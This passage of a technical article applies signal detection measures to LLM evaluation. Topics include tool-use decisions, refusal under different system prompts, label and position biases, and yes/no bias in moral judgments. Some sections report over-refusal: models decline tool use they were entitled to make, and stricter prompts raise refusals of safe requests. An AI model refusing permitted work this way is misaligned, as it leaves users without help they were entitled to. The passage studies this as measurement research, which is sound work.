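Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, for example, $a$ went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Among 18 models with reliable estimates, sensitivity correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, but the correlation was close to zero on the fourth. The criterion was less related to size. Of the 21 models with a well-determined τ and reasoning switched off, 18 leaned towards "no", but two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model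 had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. For some models, the apparent caution about tools was mostly a preference for the word "No".

The curve fits less well than these results suggest. A typical model answered "yes" for 15 percent of the harmful uses, 47 percent of the helpful ones, and 40 percent of those where the tool overshot and left the object no better off. Among the harmful uses, and among the helpful ones, the size of ΔU had no reliable effect on the share of "yes" answers. In nine of the 21 models that share never reached one half, so τ is a point on the fitted curve that the data never reach. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and its rank among the models.

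Switching on reasoning raised sensitivity only in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, it mainly reduced the tendency to answer "no". For example, Qwen3.5 27B's τ fell from 2.67 to 1.57, while its slope hardly changed.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

If sensitivity and criterion are separate properties of a model, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. They found the vector by fitting a simple classifier that predicted the model's own "yes" and "no" answers from those activations. With the vector added, the older of the two Mistral models called the tool on 55 percent of When2Call examples, up from 37 percent, and c moved from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by three points.

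Steering moved the criterion significantly towards acting in 11 of 16 models, but only four of these shifts were also clearly larger than the effect of other vectors of the same size and mostly independent of known directions for refusal and sycophancy. The team chose the strength of the vector from among those that kept d' within 25 percent of its original value, which makes the stability of d' less informative.

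The second method was distillation. The team trained four models to copy the answer probabilities of their own steered versions, then tested them without steering on situations and tools that they had not trained on:

| Model | Slope $a$ | Crossing point τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
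| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

The criterion moved a long way in all four models, although for Gemma the shift was just under twice its standard error. No change in slope was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the slopes stayed the same, and for Qwen3 8B and Mistral the data can't rule out a meaningful change. AUC gives better evidence, as it stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model on five other benchmarks where the team could compute it from answer probabilities.

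Distillation also moved c towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that the team could score. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where the model had been too cautious. Where the model had been too ready to act, balanced accuracy usually fell by a few points or barely changed, but Mistral lost about ten points on one benchmark.

Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, so the slope does respond when a model gets better at the questions. The training also brought τ close to zero. The better discrimination didn't carry over to the other benchmarks.

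### System prompts and refusals

Developers often try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. With a stricter prompt, a model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tried to separate these two effects in 13 models. They wrote eight families of prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit rules with a fallback for uncertain cases.

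Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. The effect sizes in the table are partial η², the share of the variance that a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by the other factors.

| What varied | Average d' | Average c | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 2.25 (evidence) to 2.46 (answer) | 0.30 (refuse) to 0.55 (answer) | 0.080 | 0.286 |
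| Clarity | 2.35 to 2.41 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The result is clearest for clarity. More explicit prompts made the models steadily more willing to refuse, with no significant change in d'.

Changing the prompt family shifted c by 0.25 standard deviations and d' by 0.21, but a change in c moves both z(H) and z(F) by its full amount, while a change in d' moves each by half that change. At a typical d' of 2.37, the shift in c from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 81 percent and of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. The shift in c was also more consistent. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the "refuse" prompts, while d' rose in some models and fell in others.

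These d' values measure how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, which isn't quite the same as measuring how well the models recognise harm. A model that turned down a dangerous request and offered a safe alternative counted as not refusing, which is a miss. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first sorted the responses into categories, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69 percent of 105 responses.

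The ranking of the strongest models is especially uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d' of 4.08 and GPT-6 Astra 3.14, but cost limited each of the three proprietary models to 28 to 30 different requests, at most ten of them unsafe. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the d' values changed, but the prompts still affected c more than d'.

### Temperature

In experiments on human perception, researchers can shift the criterion by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms, without affecting how well people hear or see. Cacioli tested whether sampling temperature works the same way. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures. The evidence was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer, and sensitivity was how well that confidence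 separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

From the lowest temperature to the highest, AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, and c also changed. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent. AUC rose without the model learning anything, because temperature changed its answers and the spread of their log-probabilities, which made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. Many of the extra errors may have come from improbable words, and such errors are easy to spot by their low log-probability.

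In a two-label classifier that answers with a single token, temperature only rescales the log-odds. If an evaluator samples the answers instead of taking the more probable label, a high temperature moves H and F towards one half and brings both d' and c closer to zero.

Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers. The cautious prompt shifted the criterion c by at most 0.11 and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, roughly the opposite of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals. Whether a prompt mainly shifts the criterion seems to depend on the task.

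### When the two curves have different widths

A single pair of H and F can't show whether the two distributions have the same standard deviation, since some values of d' and c will fit any pair. Testing this requires measuring H and F at several thresholds. If the evidence is normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope, $s$, is the standard deviation of the "no" items divided by that of the "yes" items, so equal standard deviations give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, most of them well below, so the evidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones.

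The straight line through A's and B's points has a slope of 1.32. If the evidence from the "no" items were 1.32 times as spread out as the evidence from the "yes" items, A and B could be the same discriminator with different thresholds. A is still the better discriminator if the slope is smaller than 1.32, as all of Cacioli's are, and B is better if it is larger.

Distillation gives a real example. On QuestBench, where a model has to judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve, it lowered Qwen3 8B's c by 1.99 and raised its d' by 0.72, which looks like a large gain in sensitivity. But AUC hardly changed, and the slope was 1.42. Moving along a line with slope $s$ changes d' by

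$$\Delta d' = -\,\frac{2(s-1)}{s+1}\,\Delta c ,$$

which comes to 0.69 here, so the shift in criterion accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain. On CaT-Bench, a test about the order of steps in recipes, the formula gives −0.13 and the actual change was −0.14. It does worse on ACPBench, where it gives −0.08 against an actual +0.16, but that benchmark has only 170 items.

The remedy is to compute AUC from the model's scores whenever they are available. A version of d' for unequal widths also exists:

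$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[\,z(H) - s\,z(F)\,] .$$

$d_a$ still assumes normal distributions. Cacioli ranks Mistral 7B ($d_a$ = 1.97) above the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B ($d_a$ = 1.39) and concludes that Mistral discriminates better. AUC gives the opposite order, with 0.71 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. If the distributions were normal, a $d_a$ of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of 0.92, so at least one of Mistral's figures must be misleading. It is probably $d_a$, because Cacioli found that it changed with how the log-probabilities were binned, whereas AUC was stable.

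A' estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates. One pair gives only one point on the curve, so the estimate depends on some assumption about the curve's shape. Some researchers use A' because they believe it makes no assumptions about distributions, but *Triangles in ROC Space* (1996) disputes this and shows that B″, the measure of bias usually used with A', can be derived from a signal detection model.

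### A zero that moves with the items

Like balanced accuracy, d' and c don't depend on the base rate, apart from sampling error and the correction for extreme rates. They do depend on the kind of items, as $b$ does. Suppose the "yes" items centre on +1, the "no" items on −1 and the threshold is at 0, so d' is 2 and c is 0. If the "no" items are replaced with easier ones centred on −3, the midpoint drops to −1 and c becomes +1. This looks like a lean towards "no", although the threshold hasn't moved.

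FLIPACT's fixed scale was meant to solve this problem but only partly solves it. The models respond to the sign of ΔU and hardly at all to its size, so τ contains almost the same information as the ordinary measures. Dong and colleagues found that, across the 21 models, τ was very nearly −0.09 + 3.22 c/d', with c and d' calculated from the same questions. A model's τ also did not reliably predict its criterion on other benchmarks. The correlation between τ and c was −0.01 on When2Call and −0.02 on QuestBench, and a positive correlation on a third benchmark depended on three models.

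It is safer to compare criteria only on the same items and to rely on differences between models or conditions rather than absolute values. Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparison of prompts meets this standard because each model answered the same requests under every prompt. The shifts in c after distillation also meet it.

A criterion of zero isn't always the best one either. If the aim is to get as many items right as possible, and π is the base rate of "yes", the best threshold under the standard model is

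$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} .$$

On a test where 80 percent of the items are "yes", A's best c is −1.83. Its actual c of −0.90 leans too little toward "yes" for that test, and the neutral threshold would be even worse. Even the best threshold gives an accuracy of only 80.4 percent, against 80 percent for always answering "yes", because A's discrimination is too weak for the evidence to outweigh such a high base rate very often.

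### More than two labels

Both measures are defined for two classes and two answers. With more labels, evaluators often keep one and merge the rest, but merging can make a model seem biased even if it favours none of the original labels. When2Call offers four replies, and a model that picked among them at random would call the tool a quarter of the time whether or not it was needed. H and F would both be 0.25, giving a d' of 0 and a c of +0.67. That c is nearly as high as gemma-2-9b's, so part of Gemma's apparent reluctance to use tools may come from the number of alternatives.

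Dong and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. On When2Call, its criterion c was −1.15 when it judged a statement as true or false, and +0.02 when it chose among calling the tool, asking a question and declining.

A *forced-choice* test avoids the criterion by presenting one correct option among several wrong ones and counting how often the model picks it. Stanislaw and Todorov add that the observer must not favour any position in advance, which an evaluator can't assume of a language model. Such tests can also be too easy. When Cacioli gave the models four possible answers to each question, the two instruction-tuned models chose correctly 97.5 and 94.5 percent of the time. When accuracy is that close to perfect, a small change in it produces a large change in d'.

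If label probabilities are available, the evaluator can compute an AUC for each pair of labels. For labels $j$ and $k$, this means ranking only the items whose true label is $j$ or $k$ by the log-odds of $j$ against $k$. The evaluator can then measure the threshold for that pair separately. Five labels give ten AUCs, which are less convenient than a single d' but can show that a model separates joy from anger very well and still cannot tell trust from anticipation.

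## What makes a model favour a label

A model's label preference, the constant $b$ in its log-odds, has several sources. To isolate one, a researcher changes it and keeps the test items the same, so the items can't be the reason if the answers shift towards one label.

### The examples in the prompt

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3, a 2020 model that people usually prompted with a few solved examples. They gave a version with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", then had it classify a balanced set of new reviews. They tested all 16 possible sequences of the four labels. When most of the examples had one label, the model mostly gave that label, which the paper calls *majority label bias*. This bias can also make one example worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0 percent without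 examples to 25.9 percent with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

The last label could matter even more. The model answered mostly "negative" after two positive examples followed by two negative ones. After three positive examples and a final negative one, nearly 90 percent of its answers were "negative". The paper calls this *recency bias*.

A model's preference for a label may be a sensible estimate of the base rate if it depends on the proportion of examples with each label, but not if it depends on the order of the examples.

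Later models also respond to the mix of labels among the examples in the prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The share of lesions the models called malignant rose almost linearly with the share of malignant examples. When malignant examples were more common for one skin tone than for another, the models' diagnoses also differed between the two groups, by up to 30 percentage points. Repeating the most common label would not produce that difference, so the models seem to have learned something like a separate base rate for each group.

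### Common words

GPT-3 also favoured labels whose names are common words, a tendency called *common token bias*. On a balanced set of 14 topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a name's frequency and how often the model used it was 0.67. The evidence for this bias is weaker than for the other two, because nobody varied the frequency of a word while holding everything else constant. With only 14 labels, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

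Zhao and colleagues found that all three biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction. With one film-review prompt, accuracy was 67 percent at the usual threshold of 0.5. Requiring a probability of 0.68 before answering "positive" would have raised it to 94 percent. A probability of 0.68 is a log-odds of 0.75, so the prompt gave the model a $b$ of about 0.75 but left its discrimination very good.

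### The vocabulary of a subject

Fei and colleagues sort label preferences by the part of the input that causes them. *Vanilla-label bias* comes from the label names alone, including how common those words are. *Context-label bias* comes from the rest of the prompt, including the choice and order of examples. *Domain-label bias* comes from the subject of the texts.

The last kind comes from the texts themselves, which the model is also supposed to respond to. Suppose each word in a 20-word tweet occurs 16 percent more often near the word "hate" than near "neutral" in the training data, though none of the words has to be hateful. If a model adds up these associations as independent clues, the log-odds of "hate" are 20 × ln 1.16, or about 3.0, which is a probability of 0.95. A neutral tweet about immigration uses many of the same words as a hostile one, so the model starts out leaning strongly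 towards "hate" for both.

To measure this push, Fei and colleagues compared a model's label probabilities on random English words with those on random words from the dataset:

$$\text{domain-label bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\,P(y \mid \text{English words}) - P(y \mid \text{dataset words})\,\right| .$$

GPT-J's shift from no preference to 0.95 for "hate" scores about 0.45 on this measure. GPT-J showed no such bias in the same comparison on a set of film reviews. Across 24 datasets, it did well where the measure was low and rarely beat random guessing where it was high, whichever examples the prompt contained.

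Random words from a hate-speech dataset include insults from its hateful tweets, so the 0.95 may partly reflect real evidence of hate. But GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets hateful, although only about half of them were.

### Labels of different lengths

Some label preferences come from how the evaluator calculates probabilities. Multiplying token probabilities penalises long labels, while taking their geometric mean favours labels with predictable endings. The product is the probability that the model will write exactly that label, but it is a poor measure of how well the label fits. A model that recognises a business story may put much of its probability on "Business", "Finance" or "Economy", none of which counts towards "Business & Finance".

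In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense isolated the effect by scoring the same model on the same questions with both rules. The model overused different labels under each rule. The size of the penalty also depends on how a model divides words into tokens. For example, the names of 20 newsgroups average 2.75 tokens in Llama 3.1 and 3.10 in Mistral 7B.

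### A preference for the letter A

Models can prefer some multiple-choice labels, such as "A" or "B", over others, even though the letters have no meaning of their own. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this using a prompt with no question and four options that were all just the word "choice". They arranged the four letters in all 24 possible orders and averaged the probability of each letter. All five models strongly preferred A, regardless of its position.

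To see whether this affects scores, the team made four versions of MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions, each with one letter that is never correct. A model that always answers A would score 0 percent on the version where A is never correct and 33 percent on the other three.

| Model | Original | A never correct | B never correct | C never correct | D never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
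| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Solar | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-2 answered A almost every time. Llama 3 strongly preferred A on the empty prompt, but this hardly affected its scores on real questions. Both models were small and were given no examples. In the real questions, A was also the first option.

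The frequency of letters in the training data can't be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found no consistent pattern of preferred letters among Llama models of different sizes, although they had the same training data. Adding examples to the prompt could even reverse a preference, as with Llama 30B, which avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

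### A judge that copies its examples

When a model is used as a judge to grade other models, a label preference can distort every score it gives. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the examples in a judge's prompt cause such a preference. One model answered questions about videos. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and responded "yes" to accept it or "no" to reject it. The team varied how many of the four examples in the judge's prompt were acceptances.

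The judge saw the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time. Two people also labelled these answers, with Claude Opus 4.7 settling their disagreements. In the table, the last two columns follow from the counts, with the human consensus as the true label:

| Dataset | "Yes" examples | Judge accepted | Humans accepted | False positives | False negatives | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
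| NExT-QA | 25% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| NExT-QA | 50% | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| NExT-QA | 50% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| NExT-QA | 75% | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.84 | −1.12 |
| MSVD-QA | 25% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| MSVD-QA | 50% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| MSVD-QA | 50% | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
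| MSVD-QA | 75% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.71 | −0.91 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the humans' on one dataset and 19.5 points higher on the other. Its d' stayed within the range of the other prompts, so the examples seem to have moved the criterion without much affecting discrimination. When only one of the four examples was an acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the humans'.

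Ahmad and colleagues conclude that examples can inflate a judge's scores but not deflate them, within the range they tested. They suggest that the judge already favoured acceptance, so examples of rejection first had to offset that preference. But with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did, so any such preference was small. They did not record the judge's log-odds, which could have tested this explanation.

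The one-sided result also depends on a single set of mostly accepting examples and a single set of mostly rejecting ones, which the team used for both datasets. The accepting set had a different mix of question types, but the team argues that this matters little because accuracy differed by only about nine points between types. The order of the examples could also have contributed to the result. The team kept the order fixed within each set, but the two sets may have ended with different labels, and for GPT-3 a single final example could outweigh three earlier ones.

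This asymmetry was found in one small judge, and other studies don't show it. The medical models followed their examples in both directions, and Reif and Schwartz found an effect once either label strongly dominated the examples. The upward shift is therefore much better established than the absence of a downward one.

### Twelve open models without correction

Known causes don't always predict which label a model will favour. Bhatt and Ivanova gave 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families a prompt with an instruction and two solved examples, and recorded their uncorrected answers on ten balanced datasets.

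On yes/no questions, the models leaned moderately towards "no". The two examples were a "no" followed by a "yes", so majority label bias would favour neither answer and recency bias would favour "yes".

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the labels were 0 for "follows", 1 for "not enough information" and 2 for "contradicts". The models strongly favoured 1, the only label that did not appear in the examples. Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2. This may reflect a preference for the digit or a tendency to avoid definite conclusions, and the share of answers each label received is not enough to tell which.

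On the four-choice questions from MMLU, the answers were spread much more evenly across the labels, but how evenly varied by subject. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as the distance between a model's label shares and an even split. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias was 0.146 in science and mathematics and 0.125 in the humanities, where the model got about 52 percent right. In social science, where it got 70 percent right, the bias was 0.038. The labels and prompt format were the same throughout.

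### When the model doesn't know

Results differ between subjects because the same label preference decides the answer only when the evidence is weak. Suppose a yes/no classifier has $b = -1$. If the evidence adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on "yes" items and subtracts 3 on "no" items, the classifier gets every item right and the preference doesn't show in its answers. If the evidence adds or subtracts only 0.5, the classifier answers "no" every time.

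Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how a model's knowledge affects its lean towards "no". For each of four models, they sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong or said it didn't know. They then asked each question in two formats, one calling for "yes" or "no" and one offering two written-out answers. They measured the lean in each format as accuracy on "no" items minus accuracy on "yes" items.

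For questions the models couldn't answer, the lean was stronger with the yes/no format in 24 of 28 model-dataset pairs. It was generally weaker when the model had relevant knowledge, even if wrong. Supplying a passage with the needed information also reduced it. When the prompt allowed "unanswerable", GPT-4o withdrew 55 to 62 percent of its "no" answers to questions it couldn't answer, but only 34 to 44 percent of its "yes" answers.

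Song and colleagues conclude that models fall back on "no" when they lack knowledge. The results also fit a constant preference for "no" in the yes/no format that becomes visible when there is little evidence to outweigh it. Some lean towards "no" is sensible, because someone who has never heard of a supposed fact may be right to doubt it, but that reason would apply equally to the written-out answers, which showed no consistent lean.

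### Size, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly across labels, as did those Bhatt and Ivanova tested. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that the most common label among four examples had less influence on larger and tuned versions of the Salamandra models. But Fei and colleagues found no improvement on datasets with strong domain-label bias as GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

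Size can also change which label a model favours. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched off. On the affirmative questions, accuracy on "yes" items minus accuracy on "no" items was +97 points at 0.6 billion parameters, +70 at 1.7 billion, −52 at 4 billion, +54 at 8 billion, −26 at 14 billion and −1 at 32 billion. The 4-billion model's more restrictive answer format may have contributed to its reversal, but the 14-billion model also reversed without that format.

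Among the strongest models in that benchmark, the same difference was +2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and close to zero for Gemma 4 31B, but +35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On these questions, "yes" always means accepting the inference, so Sonnet's result may come from accepting inferences too readily rather than from favouring the word itself.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on MMLU. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. The table gives the difference between the best and worst of the four accuracies, in percentage points, for six of the eight models:

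| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model has by far the largest gap, which fits the paper's conclusion that size greatly reduces the problem, but the gap does not shrink steadily above 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four prompts, it is 3.8 points for Qwen3 32B, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

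Reasoning had a clearer effect. When the prompt had no examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also more even in its thinking mode, where it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

Two earlier studies found the opposite. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) reports that step-by-step prompting strengthened the letter preference on MMLU, and compares the effect to confirmation bias. Song and colleagues found that it usually increased the lean towards "no". Both studies used older models, and developers have since trained many models specifically to reason before answering. In the tests of tool use described earlier, reasoning reduced the lean towards "no" in several larger models, so newer models don't generally seem to show the increase. The answer format may also matter, since step-by-step prompting improved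 Song and colleagues' results much more with written-out answers than with "yes" and "no".

A model that gives balanced answers in English may still favour a label in another language. With step-by-step prompting and no examples, Qwen3 32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

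## Telling apart a preference for a word, a position and a verdict

Suppose a model reads an inspection report and is asked, "Is the bridge safe? Answer yes or no." If it answers "yes", it may have judged the bridge safe, or it may favour the word "yes", the option listed first, or agreement with whatever claim the question contains. Agreement is a *verdict*, which a model can express without the word "yes", for example with a letter that stands for "yes".

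All four sources produce the same answer to the original question, but small changes to the prompt separate them:

| Prompt | Judges the bridge safe | Favours the word "yes" | Favours the first option | Favours agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe? Yes or no" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Is it safe? No or yes" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Is it unsafe? Yes or no" | no | yes | yes | yes |
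| "Is it safe? A for no, B for yes" | B | no effect | A | B |

Reversing the question shows whether the answer reflects a judgment, and swapping the order of the options isolates the effect of position. Replacing the words with letters separates a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict, although the prompt still has to define which letter means "yes". The model may also prefer one letter to another.

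### Film reviews and the letter B

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, ran into this problem when they asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B whether snippets of film reviews were positive or negative. The model got 100 percent of the positive snippets right but only 15 percent of the negative ones. "Positive" was option B and came last, so the model could have favoured the meaning, the letter or the position. Rearranging the options gave this pattern:

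| First line | Second line | Answer the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

Only the letter B appears in all four favoured answers. The second arrangement alone would have suggested a preference for the last option, because B was still at the bottom.

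Papadatos and Freedman then changed the options to "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy became 75 percent on positive snippets and 96 percent on negative ones, which raised J from 0.15 to 0.71. The model now leaned somewhat towards "(N) Negative". They reported only one arrangement of the new letters, so this lean could come from the letter, the meaning or the position.

### All eight combinations

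A full test crosses the changes, which means that it uses every combination of them. For the bridge, the question can be "Is it safe?" or "Is it unsafe?", A can mean "yes" or "no", and the option meaning "yes" can come first or second. That makes eight prompts. Here are the shares of affirmative answers from an invented model:

| Options as printed | "Is it safe?" | "Is it unsafe?" |
|---|---|---|
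| A for yes, B for no | 95% | 75% |
| B for no, A for yes | 75% | 55% |
| B for yes, A for no | 85% | 65% |
| A for no, B for yes | 65% | 45% |

The average of all eight is 70 percent. Since half the questions are the opposite of the other half, a model with consistent judgments and no preferences would average 50 percent. The extra 20 points are a preference for the affirmative verdict.

The other effects come from comparing halves of the table. The model agrees 80 percent of the time that the bridge is safe and 60 percent of the time that it is unsafe, so its judgment moves the answer 10 points either way from the average. It answers "yes" 80 percent of the time when that option comes first and 60 percent when it comes second, so position also moves the answer 10 points either way. It answers "yes" 75 percent of the time when A means "yes" and 65 percent when B does, which is a 5-point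 preference for A.

Suppose the same model answers in words and has a 20-point preference for the word "no". It says "yes" to "Is it safe?" 70 percent of the time when "yes" is printed first and 50 percent when "no" is first. For "Is it unsafe?" the figures are 50 and 30 percent. The four figures average 50 percent because the preference for agreeing and the preference for "no" cancel out. The yes/no test therefore detects a position effect but no lean towards either word.

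The effects in this example add up, but real effects don't always do so. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes problems about drawing marbles of two colours from a bag. When purple came before white in the prompt, GPT-4o mini put nearly all its probability on purple, however many marbles of each colour there were. When white came first, it picked the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 problems. An average over the two orders would not describe the model's behaviour in either one.

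### Twenty moral dilemmas

Haonan Huang applied crossed designs on a large scale in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study used 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option should produce the better outcome and the other follows a moral rule. Ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations that differed in the amount of reasoning requested, for a total of 1,353,104 trials. Some providers' models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover 18.

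The first crossing used real yes/no answers. Each pair of prompts differed in a single word, "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE", and Huang repeated the comparison over 12 pairs of forms and both printed orders. Let $d_{\text{yes first}}$ and $d_{\text{no first}}$ be the lean towards "yes" in each order, averaged over the two verbs, on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Then

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}), \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}).$$

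The second crossing was the eight-prompt design with letters, which measures the lean towards the affirmative verdict. On the same scale, the invented bridge model would score +0.40 for verdict. These are the results for three models with reasoning off:

| Model | Lean with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
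| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A negative word score means the model tends towards "no", and a negative position score means it tends towards the last option. When "yes" was printed first, Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" less than 5 percent of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". When "no" was first, it answered "yes" about 25 percent of the time.

Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no" was −0.70 with words, −0.13 with the numerals 1 and 2, and close to zero with letters. Having no firm view would not explain this difference. Someone undecided could reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether they approve and when asked whether they oppose, but they should then also choose the letter for "no" both times. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on nearly as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5 but had hardly any word preference. The largest apparent biases in the study therefore seem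 to be surface effects of word and position. The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is incomplete, however, because many of its replies did not fit the required format, and its result with letters rests on 11 dilemmas.

With letters as labels, Sonnet 4.5 still had a pull of 0.40 towards B. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.32 towards B, which disappeared when the labels were 1 and 2.

Luna shows the opposite pattern. It would pass a test that reversed the question and balanced the order of "yes" and "no", but when the labels were letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71 percent of the time. It leaned the same way with numerals, plus and minus signs, and other labels. Sonnet 5 had smaller verdict leans of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations, and GPT-5.4 mini had one of +0.22.

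Huang calls this a hidden component, but it isn't obvious why a yes/no test would hide it. Answering "yes" gives the affirmative verdict, so a preference for that verdict should raise the word score too. If the effects are additive, Luna, like the bridge model, must have an opposing preference for the word "no", of about 0.45. Alternatively, the instruction to translate a verdict into a letter might create a preference that Luna doesn't have when it answers in words. The two crossings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

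Reasoning reduced the surface effects when the models actually reasoned. When "yes" came first, the lean moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its position preference but kept its word preference. Luna's apparent lean stayed at about −0.08 at every level of effort, while its verdict lean fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. The name of a setting can be misleading, because Sonnet 5 at "low" effort used no reasoning tokens on 99 percent of calls.

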